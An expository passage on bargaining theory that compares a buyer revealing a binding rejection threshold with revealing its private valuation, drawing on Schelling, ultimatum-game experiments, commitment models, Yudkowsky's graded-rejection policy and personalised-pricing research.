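# Revealing a Conditional Strategy versus Revealing a Private Valuation in Bargaining

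## Two things a bargainer can reveal

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which two or more players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how. In the textbook case, the sale of a single good, the buyer and seller both prefer a sale to no sale but disagree about the price. What each side knows about the other affects that price. A buyer can reveal to the seller how much the good is worth to it, or how it will respond to each price the seller might name. Economic theory reaches opposite conclusions about these two disclosures.

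Suppose a seller can supply a good at a cost of 40 and a buyer would pay at most 100 for it. This maximum is the buyer's valuation, which many writers call its willingness to pay or reservation price. The surplus is the valuation minus the seller's cost, here 60. At a price of p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p, which add up to 60 whatever p is. The price therefore only determines how the surplus is divided. At a price of 70, for example, each side gets 30.

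Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both sides at least as well off as no sale, so it is hard to predict the price. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that at any outcome in such a range, at least one party would have conceded more if pressed, and the other party knows it. A seller who insists on 90 would take 60 rather than lose the sale, and a buyer who insists on 50 would pay 80. Schelling tried to explain the outcome by the tactics the parties use. Game theorists can also get a definite answer by specifying who makes an offer and what happens if the other side refuses it.

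### The ultimatum game and the posted price

The simplest procedure, the ultimatum game, allows one offer and one reply. In CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game*, a proposer provisionally holds a sum of money, say $100, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts an offer of $35, the responder gets $35 and the proposer keeps $65. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

The standard prediction comes from backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount possible. With ten one-dollar bills to divide, the proposer offers one and keeps nine.

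People depart from this prediction in experiments. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, report that proposers offer around 40 to 50 per cent of the sum on average, and that acceptance rates quickly approach zero for offers below 20 per cent. The prediction is still a useful benchmark because it isolates what follows from self-interest alone.

*Auctioning the right to play ultimatum games and the impact on equilibrium selection* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2013) defines a responder's strategy as a function that assigns "accept" or "reject" to every offer the proposer could make. Such a rule is a conditional strategy. With eleven possible offers, from zero to ten dollars, there are 2,048 of them. Most are odd, such as accepting three dollars, rejecting four and accepting five. The strategies of interest, called rejection thresholds, reject every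 offer below a single cut-off and accept the rest.

Thresholds create a difficulty for the standard prediction. Shachat and Swarthout observe that a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, supports any division of the ten dollars. For example, in a split of seven for the proposer and three for the responder, the proposer offers three and the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less. The proposer can't gain by changing the offer, because a lower one would earn nothing and a higher one would give money away. The responder does best to accept three, and planning to refuse two loses the responder no money because that offer never comes. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out because a responder who did face an offer of two would take it.

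So something must hold the responder to a high threshold. A strategy is binding when its owner cannot or will not abandon it once the offer is made, even if abandoning it would earn them more money. Chlass and Miettinen, who study ultimatum experiments, describe precommitment as making it prohibitively costly or impossible to back down. Some people will refuse to back down even without an outside device to bind them. CORE Econ models a responder who takes satisfaction in punishing any offer below an even split of $100. If that satisfaction equals the amount by which the offer falls short of $50, she prefers to refuse anything under $25.

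A posted price is an ultimatum in which the seller names one price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) used this equivalence in the laboratory. Sellers chose a price from a chart, with $10 to divide. At a price of $9, a purchase gave the seller $9 and the buyer $1, and a refusal gave both nothing. Sellers offered buyers significantly less than proposers who were simply asked to divide $10, so the wording affects behaviour even though the money is the same.

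In the example with a cost of 40 and a valuation of 100, posting a price of 70 amounts to offering the buyer 30 out of 60, and posting 95 amounts to offering 5. If the seller knows the valuation and prices come in whole units, backward induction gives a price of 99, or 100 if an indifferent buyer buys. The rest of the argument assumes that an indifferent buyer does buy. The result depends on who proposes, since the same reasoning would give 40 if the buyer could name the only price.

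### The same seller, two disclosures

Suppose the seller learns, before it posts a price, that the buyer has a binding commitment to refuse any price above 50. A price above 50 now earns the seller nothing, a price of 50 earns it 10, and anything lower earns less. The seller therefore posts 50, and the buyer keeps 50 of the surplus.

Now suppose the seller learns only that the good is worth 100 to the buyer. The buyer is not committed to any response, so the seller infers by backward induction that the buyer will accept any price up to 100. The seller posts 100, and the buyer gets no surplus.

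| What the seller learns | Highest price the buyer will accept | Price posted | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer will refuse any price above 50, and is bound to | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| The buyer values the good at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) analyses the second case with a consumer who can show a monopolist verifiable evidence of her type. A bargainer's type is the set of private facts that fix its payoffs. In the paper's general model, it can include characteristics such as income that affect the valuation; in the example here, it is just the number 100. Neither the firm nor the consumer can commit to a strategy. In one equilibrium, every type of consumer reveals herself fully, and the monopolist charges each her exact valuation and takes the whole surplus. A seller who does not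 know the valuation has more difficulty setting the price, so some buyers may do better.

With either disclosure, the seller learns the highest price the buyer will accept and posts that price. Yet the buyer gets most of the surplus when it reveals its conditional strategy and none when it reveals its valuation.

Facing a price of 50 rather than 100 benefits a buyer only if the good is worth more than 50 to him. A buyer whose valuation really was 50 would also face a price of 50, but would gain nothing. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who wants to persuade a seller that he would not pay more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, making the house worth only $16,000 to him. He would then get it for $16,000, but be no better off than if he had paid $20,000. Alternatively, he could make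 an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Paying even slightly more than $16,000 would then cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. But the house is still worth $20,000 to him, so if he buys it for $16,000 he is $4,000 ahead.

The buyer therefore gains the difference between its valuation and the highest price it will accept. A seller who learns only the valuation has no reason to believe the two differ. By making the bet, the buyer creates a difference that it can show to the seller.

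The usual terms blur the distinction between a valuation and a threshold. "Reservation price" often means the valuation, but Hoffman and colleagues use "reservation value" for a threshold, the amount that a responder will reject. The loose usage does no harm when a buyer cares only about money and has made no commitments, because its valuation and threshold are then the same. Schelling wrote that commitments change the "true" reservation prices for all practical purposes. In the terms used here, a commitment changes only the buyer's threshold, and its valuation stays at 100.

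### Whether a disclosure is observed, believed and binding

The table assumes that the seller observes the disclosure before naming a price and believes it. The first row also assumes that the threshold binds the buyer. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Whether a commitment works depends partly on when the other side learns of it. If the buyer has bound itself to refuse anything above 50, but the seller has not heard of this and posts 100, there is no sale and the whole surplus of 60 is lost. Schelling imagined parties who bargain by letter, where a commitment takes effect when it is signed but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible commitments before either letter arrives. Unclear observation can also be a problem. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows in a theoretical model that even slight noise in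 how the second player observes the first player's choice eliminates the first mover's advantage.

A proposer can also learn thresholds from experience, without being told them. Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, describes an experiment he ran with Eyal Winter in which people played many rounds of the ultimatum game over 100 points, sometimes against computer programs without knowing it. The average offer in the last ten rounds was about 42 in a session with twenty human players and no programs, and about 33 in a session where some responders were programs with thresholds between 23 and 26. The programmed thresholds were not the only influence on what people offered, because programs also played some of the proposers and made similarly low offers, which may have made human responders willing to accept less.

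Schelling noted that the truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood. A doctor can vouch for a person's health, and audited books can prove a firm's costs. A buyer who values the good at 100 has no such evidence for the claim that it is worth only 50 to them, but if they have bound themselves by a bet or contract to pay no more than 50, they can show it to the seller. The basic model of Ali and colleagues assumes that only a bargainer of a given type has the evidence that reveals that type, so the other side has no reason to doubt it.

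If the seller believes a threshold that does not bind the buyer, it posts 50, and the bluff earns the buyer as much as a real commitment would. The outcomes differ only if the seller tests the threshold. At a price of 80, an unbound buyer accepts and keeps 20, while a bound buyer refuses and both sides get nothing.

A commitment can also be partly binding. Suppose the buyer will forfeit 20 to a third party if it pays more than 50. At a price of 80 it would pay a total of 100, which equals its valuation, so by the convention above it buys. The seller therefore posts 80 and gains 40, the third party collects 20, and the buyer gains nothing. To make every price above 50 unattractive, the forfeit has to be at least 50. Even a large forfeit may fail if the seller can reach the third party. Schelling described how the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the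 bet. If the third party refused, the seller would threaten to sell at the buyer's price, which would leave the third party with nothing.

None of this applies to a valuation, which is a fact about the buyer and needs no enforcement. A seller who observes and believes that the good is worth 100 to the buyer can charge 100, unless something else binds the buyer to refuse.

### Bargaining through an agent

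Many bargainers are agents acting for another person or firm, called the principal. An agent's limit is the worst price that the principal authorises it to accept. Schelling's buyer could be an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000. If the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this, the buyer wins, unless the seller has already committed itself to a higher price. The limit works as a threshold because the agent cannot change it. It need not equal the principal's valuation, and here it is $4,000 lower.

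Software lets a bargainer show the other side much more than a letter of instruction. An AI agent could reveal its policy, the rule that maps everything in its input (instructions, limit, conversation) to its next action. Game theorists have studied a pure form of this openness since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which agents commit to source code and inspect each other's programs before they interact. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists two obstacles: an agent may be unable to inspect the code fully, and the code's owner may modify it after the inspection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

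Much of this work is about revealing a strategy, and little of it deals with private facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton make this criticism of the earlier literature on mutually transparent computer agents in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They argue that it showed how conditional commitments can make cooperation possible when everyone knows the payoffs, but neglected the inefficiencies that private information causes.

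A publicly known model can involve both kinds of revelation. Suppose a buyer's agent runs on a model that anyone can download, while the buyer's instructions to it stay private. The model might embody a type-dependent strategy, meaning a rule that sets the agent's response based on the buyer's type (here, the buyer's valuation) and the seller's offer. If the rule is "Accept any price up to half the valuation", the agent accepts up to 50 for a buyer with a valuation of 100 and up to 40 for a buyer with a valuation of 80. A seller who knows this rule but not the valuation doesn't know which threshold it faces. If the rule is "Accept any price up to the valuation", the agent will accept a price that leaves the buyer no gain. By running the same model, a seller may learn that the agent will stick to a refusal, or may find a way to work out the buyer's valuation and charge that.

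## A publicly fixed rejection threshold

The buyer who refused any price above 50 could have kept even more of the surplus by setting a lower threshold. The seller's cost was 40, so it would have accepted less than 50, and each unit off the price would have moved one unit of surplus from the seller to the buyer. Schelling built his essay on this kind of self-restraint, and called it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

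### How low the threshold can go

Suppose the buyer publicly fixes a binding threshold, T, before the seller posts a price. The cost is 40, the valuation is 100, and both sides know these numbers. Backward induction starts with the last step:

1. The buyer responds to the price. It has nothing left to decide, because the threshold makes it buy at T or less and refuse anything higher.
2. Before that, the seller posts a price. Any price p up to T earns the seller p − 40, and any higher price earns nothing. If T is 40 or more, the seller therefore posts exactly T. If T is below 40, every price the buyer would accept loses the seller money, so there is no sale.
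3. Before that, the buyer chooses T. It gains 100 − T if T is 40 or more, and nothing if T is lower.

The buyer's best threshold is 40, which gives it the whole surplus of 60. This assumes that a seller who gains nothing from a sale still sells. If such a seller would refuse, the buyer sets T at 41 and keeps 59. By fixing its response in advance, the buyer in effect sets the price, which the seller can only accept or reject.

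Schelling compared this with "last clear chance", a legal doctrine under which liability depends on which party had the last opportunity to prevent an accident. Once the buyer has fixed T at 41, only the seller can still save the surplus, and only by selling at 41 or less.

The buyer's commitment has to depend on the price, because vowing never to buy gets the buyer nothing and vowing to buy at any price lets the seller overcharge. Schelling made the same point with a small two-player game in which one player gains nothing by committing to a single move in advance, and has to commit to a different reply to each of the other player's moves. A threshold of 41 combines a threat to refuse 42 with an assurance of accepting 41. Only the threat needs enforcing, since a buyer who values the good at 100 is happy to pay 41.

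A very low threshold is risky if the buyer is unsure of the seller's cost. Suppose the house is worth 100 to the buyer and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 60. A threshold of 40 gains the buyer 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 30. A threshold of 60 always leads to a sale and gains the buyer 40. The buyer should therefore demand less than it would if it knew the cost was 40. One of the dangers of commitment that Schelling listed is that a bargainer may fix a position the other side cannot accept. He also allowed for a seller so enraged by the tactic that he keeps the house out of spite.

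Most of Schelling's real examples involve reputation or politics, and few involve a formal contract. Union leaders who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less than $2. The leaders then cannot settle for less without losing their positions, and management knows it. A firm that bargains with many customers can say that it would have to extend any concession to all of them. Schelling thought that such commitments usually need a principle or a round number behind them. A negotiator who claims to be immovable at $2.07½ is hard to believe, unless the figure comes from a rule such as matching the cost of living.

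### A threshold the seller cannot see

Suppose the buyer fixes its threshold at 41 but the seller cannot find this out. The seller's price then cannot depend on the threshold, so a threshold of 41 never does better for the buyer than a threshold of 100. At prices up to 41, the buyer buys under either threshold. At prices from 42 to 99, the lower threshold makes it refuse a purchase that would have benefited it, and at 100 it gains nothing either way. Game theorists call the lower threshold weakly dominated because another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

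A seller who expects the buyer to avoid dominated strategies therefore posts 100, and a secret threshold then only prevents the sale.

*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) tests the role of visibility with a different commitment. Two players each demand part of 100 points, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Player A goes first. If player B sees A's demand, B can only take what is left, so A can demand almost everything. But B can commit in advance not to look. If A knows B has done this, Poulsen predicts that each will demand half. If A cannot tell whether B will look, B's choice cannot influence A, and B does better to look and take whatever remains.

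Poulsen ran four versions of the game with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen, who each played 15 rounds. The B players learned to make the predicted choice whether or not A could observe it, but they took considerably longer to learn to avoid information when avoiding it was profitable. Poulsen suggests that people start out biased toward thinking information is good, because in most everyday decisions it is. So people respond to whether the other side can see a commitment, but they may need a lot of practice before they use one well.

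### A threshold the seller sees imperfectly

A seller may also have evidence about the threshold that is occasionally wrong. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* shows that even slight noise removes the first mover's advantage. This result concerns pure-strategy equilibria, in which neither player randomises.

Suppose, for example, that the buyer can pay a fee of 1 to bind itself to refuse any price above 50. The seller then receives a report on whether the buyer has done so, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the buyer does not commit, and the seller posts 100 and dismisses any report of a threshold as a mistake. The buyer cannot always commit in equilibrium, because the seller would then treat a report of no threshold as an error and still post 50, so the buyer could save the fee and face the same price.

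The fee matters because without it the buyer would be indifferent about dropping the threshold, and a price of 50 could survive as an equilibrium. But so could a price of 100, because a seller who ignores reports of thresholds gives the buyer no reason to set the threshold at one price rather than another. A seller who observed the threshold perfectly could not ignore it.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. They showed that games with noisy observation also have a mixed equilibrium whose outcome approaches the outcome under perfect observation as the noise disappears, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that favours this equilibrium.

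In this equilibrium of the example, the buyer pays for the threshold about 99.8 per cent of the time. A seller who receives a report of "no threshold" therefore thinks there is a one-in-six chance that it is true. Posting 100 would give the seller a one-in-six chance of earning 60, or 10 on average, the same as posting 50. The seller is therefore willing to randomise, and posts 100 after about 2 per cent of these reports. This risk is just enough to make the fee worth paying. The buyer's average gain is almost exactly 49, the same as with perfect observation.

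Both results are correct, but they describe different equilibria of the same game, and the dispute is over which one the players would reach. If sellers take the evidence of a threshold seriously, a 1 per cent error rate costs the buyer almost nothing. If they have come to expect that buyers don't commit, the same error rate gives them a reason to disregard the evidence.

### A threshold the buyer can abandon

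A visible threshold also doesn't help the buyer if the seller knows the buyer can drop it without penalty. At a price of 99, the buyer gains 1 by dropping the threshold and buying. The buyer again has a real decision at the last step of the game, so the seller can charge what it would have charged if the buyer had announced nothing.

A penalty for dropping the threshold helps only if it is large enough. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders in an ultimatum game choose both a minimum acceptable offer and the cost they would pay if they accepted less.

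If the cost is below the responder's minimum, a self-interested proposer offers just enough to cover the cost, and the responder ends up with nothing, like the buyer who would forfeit only 20. To secure her minimum, she has to set the cost at least that high.

Even so, fewer than 40 per cent of responders chose a cost high enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when they faced a full commitment. Women and people averse to inequality were more likely to commit only partially.

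Chen and colleagues tested whether responders committed only partially so that they could still reach an agreement if the proposer also had a firm minimum. They told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and the results suggested that keeping an agreement possible was not the reason. Some people may be reluctant to give up the option of changing their minds, even if keeping it makes them less convincing.

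### When both sides commit

So far, the derivation has let only the buyer commit. Schelling imagined a society in which anyone could make an offer final by saying "cross my heart". If both sides in that society know each other's limits, the first to commit wins, because the other can only accept or lose the deal. If they bargain by letter, though, their commitments may conflict.

Parties can still be tempted to commit despite this danger. Suppose two parties will split a surplus of 60 equally if neither is committed. Each can try to commit to taking all 60, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. If only one party succeeds, the other gives in and gets nothing. If both succeed, the deal fails.

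| | Other side does not try | Other side tries |
|---|---|---|
| **You do not try** | 30 for you, 30 for the other | 15 for you, 45 for the other |
| **You try** | 45 for you, 15 for the other | 22.5 for each |

The numbers are average gains. Trying to commit is better for each party whatever the other does, yet when both try, a quarter of the deals fail and both end up worse off than if neither had tried. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) cites a more general 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which commitments succeed only some of the time and the parties may also wait. In its unique equilibrium, both sides attempt to commit to the whole surplus.

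Other models give less pessimistic results. Chung and Wood (2019), in *Threats and promises in bargaining*, show that the order in which bargainers try to commit matters. A bargainer who commits first can make a moderate threat, which leaves the other side enough that it prefers not to threaten back. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, assumes that conceding has a cost that depends on what a party has demanded. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once, but there are also equilibria with delay.

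An impasse gives both parties a reason to undo their commitments. Schelling noted that they may still fail to do so, because each way out leads to a different division and they disagree over which to take. Being hard to reach can help a bargainer avoid an impasse. If the seller knows that the buyer cannot receive messages, it knows that announcing its own commitment will not stop the buyer from committing, so it may decide not to commit.

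### What people do with a public threshold

Chlaß and Miettinen ran the most direct test of these predictions, with 288 students in Jena, Germany. A proposer and a responder had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so an agreement was worth 10 euros more to the pair than an impasse. Participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and met each of the 16 players in the other role once. A third of them played each version of the game:

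- In the ultimatum version, the responder fixed a minimum acceptable offer and the proposer made an offer without seeing it.
- In the one-sided version, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer. The responder could raise the minimum afterwards but could not go below it.
- In the two-sided version, both players committed to a minimum share at the same time, and both saw the two commitments before the proposer made an offer.

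The responder's minimum was binding even in the ultimatum version, since it automatically determined whether she accepted the offer. Comparing this version with the one-sided version therefore comes close to isolating the effect of making the minimum visible.

If everyone cares only about money, the proposer in the ultimatum version keeps all 12 euros. In the one-sided version, the responder commits to 10, and the proposer settles for the 2 he would get anyway. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that the two-sided version should also end with 10 for the responder. The proposer should not commit, since he can wait to see the responder's minimum and then offer exactly that. Committing can only hurt him, because his own minimum may be incompatible with the responder's.

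Responders did commit, but much less aggressively than this. Their average commitment across the one-sided and two-sided versions was about 6.4 euros, and the most common was 6 euros, an even split. The average probably overstates the typical choice a little, because the regression treats a commitment of 6 as anywhere from 6 to 6.99. No responder committed to 10. Proposers, by contrast, became more demanding over time in the ultimatum version, even though they were in almost the same strategic position as a responder who could commit.

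Chlaß and Miettinen also estimated how behaviour in the last round, after participants had gained experience, differed from the ultimatum version:

| Difference from the ultimatum version in the last round | Responder commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|
| Responder's minimum (euros) | +2.74 | +2.40 |
| Responder's payoff (euros) | +2.31 | +2.42 |
| Proposer's payoff (euros) | −0.19, not significant | +0.21, not significant |
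| Probability of agreement (percentage points) | +21.2 | +25.7 |

A public threshold clearly benefited responders, mainly by saving deals that would otherwise have failed. In theory, no deals fail in any version, and every euro the responder gains comes from the proposer. In the experiment, proposers lost no significant amount. Each agreement creates 10 euros, so 21 more agreements per 100 pairs add about 2.1 euros per pair, which matches the combined change in the two payoffs in the one-sided version. Proposers who saw the responder's minimum did not have to guess what would be refused, while those in the ultimatum version did and often guessed wrong.

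Chlaß and Miettinen contradict themselves on who did better when only the responder could commit. They write in their conclusion that the responder earned more than the proposer, but in their results section they find that the two earned essentially the same over the 16 rounds (p = 0.507, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half of the time). Their last-round estimates put the responder slightly ahead, at 5.94 euros against 5.73, but they report no test of that difference. The results section is safer to rely on. It also fits their abstract, where they write that the payoff differences in the commitment games did not follow the theory. They repeat this in the abstract of the journal version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026).

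A taste for fairness isn't enough to explain why responders stopped near an even split, because proposers in the ultimatum version presumably had the same taste and demanded more. Chlaß and Miettinen prefer an explanation based on reciprocity, which recalls Schelling's spiteful seller. They consider a player who resents an opponent for taking away any chance of earning at least 6 euros. Each euro the opponent receives then bothers him as much as losing two-thirds of a euro himself.

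Suppose a responder commits to a threshold of 7 euros. If the proposer gives in, he gets 5 euros, but he resents the responder's 7 euros as much as losing 4.67, so the deal is worth only 0.33 to him. He prefers an impasse, which gives him 2 euros and the responder nothing. He does not resent a threshold of 6, and he accepts it. The responder's best commitment is therefore 6.

The same assumption predicts less generous deals in the ultimatum version. An impasse there still leaves the proposer with 2 euros, so refusing is a weaker punishment. A resentful responder does equally well by accepting 4 euros or refusing, so a proposer needs to offer only 4. The average minimum in that version was about 4 by the last round. This fits well, but Chlaß and Miettinen chose the two-thirds figure to match the data, so the 4 euros is not an independent prediction.

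They also find evidence for a preference for equal opportunities. A proposer in an ultimatum game can choose among many offers, while the responder can only accept or refuse. A moderate public commitment removes some of the proposer's options, which may make both sides more willing to agree.

In the two-sided version, proposers committed even though in theory they should not have. By the last round, almost everyone in both roles had committed to 5 or 6 euros, and clashes had nearly disappeared. So two-sided commitment need not lead to the frequent impasses predicted in theory. But these participants had 12 euros to split, with an obvious even division, and 16 rounds to learn that others would settle on it.

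It is less clear how much people worry about a clash. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, as Chlaß and Miettinen describe it, responders did not change their commitments when they learned of the proposer's. In Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, responders committed to slightly less when proposers could commit as well.

A bargainer can also commit by sending a delegate with different incentives. An agent who receives a bonus only if the price is 50 or less has a reason to refuse 60, even if her principal would pay it. Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001) tested this in an ultimatum experiment where the other side could observe the delegate's incentives. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, both proposers and responders benefited from using a delegate. However, the players did not commit simultaneously, so the experiment does not show what happens when two delegates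 have incompatible incentives.

### Refusing unfair offers only some of the time

A hard threshold destroys the whole surplus whenever the other side asks for even slightly too much. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed a softer policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the post after one of its workshops.

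Yudkowsky's example has two agents who can read each other's source code. Each gets 12 if they cooperate fully and 8 if they fail to cooperate. One agent insists on an arrangement that gives it 14 and the other 9. The second agent would gain 1 by accepting, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will offer it only this bargain.

Suppose the first agent honestly believes that the fair division is 13 for itself and 11 for the other. Accepting this would still reward agents for having a self-serving idea of fairness. But the second agent can safely accept an outcome in which it gets 10 and the first gets 11. The first agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had from an equal division, so it gains nothing by its demand. Both agents still get more than the 8 they would get without cooperation. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair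 bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

If the two sides can't find such an intermediate bargain, the responder can create one by randomising. Shlomi describes this version in a forum comment that credits Yudkowsky's post. If a fair deal gives each side $10 and the proposer offers a deal that gives itself $15 and the responder $4, the responder accepts with a probability below two-thirds, so that the proposer expects less than $10.

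The same method works for a posted price. Suppose the buyer considers 70 fair, which gives each side 30. A seller who asks for a higher price, p, gains p − 40 if the buyer accepts. To make the higher price unprofitable, the buyer accepts it with a probability below

(70 − 40) / (p − 40).

At a price of 80, this is 30/40, so the buyer accepts with a probability just under three-quarters. The seller's average gain is just under 30, slightly less than it would have earned by asking for 70. The table compares this policy, graded rejection, with a hard threshold of 70. It lists upper limits, and the actual acceptance probabilities are just below them.

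| Price asked | Chance of acceptance | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Average surplus lost | Surplus lost with a hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 3/4 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| 90 | 3/5 | 6 | 30 | 24 | 60 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A seller who has seen the policy and cares only about money asks for 70 under either policy. The results differ if the seller asks for 80, either because they have not seen the policy or because they believe 80 is the fair price and will not go lower. A hard threshold then always prevents the sale, and the whole 60 is lost. With graded rejection, the average loss is only 15.

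A hard threshold can be better for the buyer, though, against a seller who would give in. A seller who insists on 80 loses 30 against a hard threshold but almost nothing against graded rejection. Under graded rejection, a seller who mildly prefers 80 on principle will therefore probably keep asking for it, and the buyer will get an average of 15. Under a hard threshold, the buyer gets 30 if the seller gives in and nothing otherwise, so the hard threshold is better if more than half of such sellers would give in.

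Under graded rejection, a buyer who demands more of the surplus has to reject high prices more often, and one who demands nearly all of it is back to a hard threshold. If the buyer claims that 50 is fair, it can accept a price of 80 less than a quarter of the time. If it claims that 40 is fair, the seller gains nothing from a fair deal, so the buyer has to refuse every higher price.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post debated how much worse off an unfair demand should leave the party making it. One proposed that each party should get what the other considers fair for it. If the buyer thinks 70 is fair and the seller thinks 80 is, the buyer would get 20 and the seller 30, which they could achieve by trading at 76 with a probability of five-sixths. This loses 10 of the surplus, less than the 15 lost when the seller asks for 80. But the seller gets 30 whatever price it claims is fair, so exaggerating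 only hurts the buyer. Another commenter objected that a seller with even a slight wish to harm the buyer would then exaggerate. A small penalty removes this temptation but loses a little more of the surplus when the disagreement is honest.

The penalty also has to be larger if some buyers always accept exploitative prices. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few agents who accept exploitative deals can make it profitable to demand such deals from everyone. Suppose one buyer in ten always accepts 80 and the seller can't tell which. A price of 70 is then more profitable than 80 only if the other nine accept 80 with a probability below about 0.72, rather than 0.75.

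The buyer also needs to know more about the seller than it does with a hard threshold. If the seller's cost is actually 60, not 40, the seller gains only 10 from a price of 70. At a price of 100, which the buyer accepts about half of the time, the seller gains about 20 on average, so the policy now rewards the most extreme demand. A hard threshold of 70 would still have produced a sale at 70. Yudkowsky warned that the calculation must include the other side's costs and alternatives. Repeated offers cause a similar problem. If a seller can ask for 80 again after a refusal and the buyer makes a new random draw each time, the chance of a sale within two attempts rises to almost 94 per cent, which makes asking for 80 more profitable than asking for 70.

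*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. But a definition of fairness does not make a player keep to its policy. When the random draw requires refusing a price of 80, the buyer has to give up a gain of 20, just as it would with a hard threshold. A program can easily make the draw, but its owner may not be bound by the result. The seller will also find this policy harder to check than a hard threshold. One sale at 80 proves that a hard threshold of 70 was a bluff, but it is consistent with a policy of accepting 80 three-quarters of the time.

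## A revealed willingness to pay

A buyer with no binding threshold can still keep part of the surplus if the seller doesn't know the buyer's valuation. The seller then has to guess it, and loses the sale if the guess is too high.

### The price for an unknown valuation

The standard illustration, which Ali and colleagues use as their starting point, has a seller with no costs and a buyer whose valuation, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows these odds but does not know v. If it posts a price of p, the buyer buys when v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p. The seller's expected gain is therefore

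p(1 − p).

A higher price earns more from each sale but makes a sale less likely. The seller does best with a price of 0.5, which gives it a sale half of the time and an expected gain of 0.25. A price of 0.4 or 0.6 would lower the expected gain to 0.24.

At a price of 1/2, a buyer with a valuation below 1/2 doesn't buy and gains nothing. A buyer with a higher valuation v gains v − 1/2, which averages 1/4 across such buyers. Half of all buyers have valuations above 1/2, so the buyer's expected gain is 1/8.

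The two gains add up to 3/8. If the buyer always got the good, the average surplus would equal the average valuation, 1/2. The missing 1/8 is the value of the good to buyers who refuse the price, even though supplying them would cost the seller nothing.

The same calculation works for a seller with a cost of 40. If the seller knows only that the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, it posts a price of 70. A buyer with a valuation of 100 then pays 70 and keeps 30.

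### The price for a known valuation

If the seller sees v before posting a price, it charges exactly v, as it charged 100 in the earlier example. It always makes a sale, so its expected gain is the average valuation, 1/2, and the buyer gains nothing.

| What the seller knows | Price | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
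| The valuation | v | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing the valuation doubles the seller's gain. Half of the increase comes from sales that would not have happened otherwise, and half comes from charging more to buyers who would have bought anyway. Only buyers with valuations above 1/2 lose. Buyers with lower valuations used to go without the good and now pay exactly what it is worth to them, so they are no better or worse off.

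This result depends on several assumptions:

- There is only one seller. If two sellers offered identical goods, each would undercut the other until the price reached their cost, and knowing the buyer's valuation would not help either of them.
- The offer is final. A buyer who can make a counter-offer, or who expects a lower price tomorrow, has a reason to refuse a price equal to its valuation.
- Buyers cannot resell the good. Otherwise a buyer who paid 0.3 could sell it to someone from whom the seller hoped to get 0.9.
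- The buyer accepts any price up to its valuation, so it has no binding threshold below that.

### Showing everything or nothing

A buyer might try to avoid this outcome by keeping its valuation private. But if buyers can prove their valuations, the seller may draw conclusions about those who choose not to.

Ali and colleagues analyse this problem as a game in which the buyer learns its valuation, then decides what evidence to show before the seller posts a price. The buyer may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. With all-or-nothing evidence, the buyer either proves its exact valuation or shows nothing, much as an internet user either lets a website track them or opts out.

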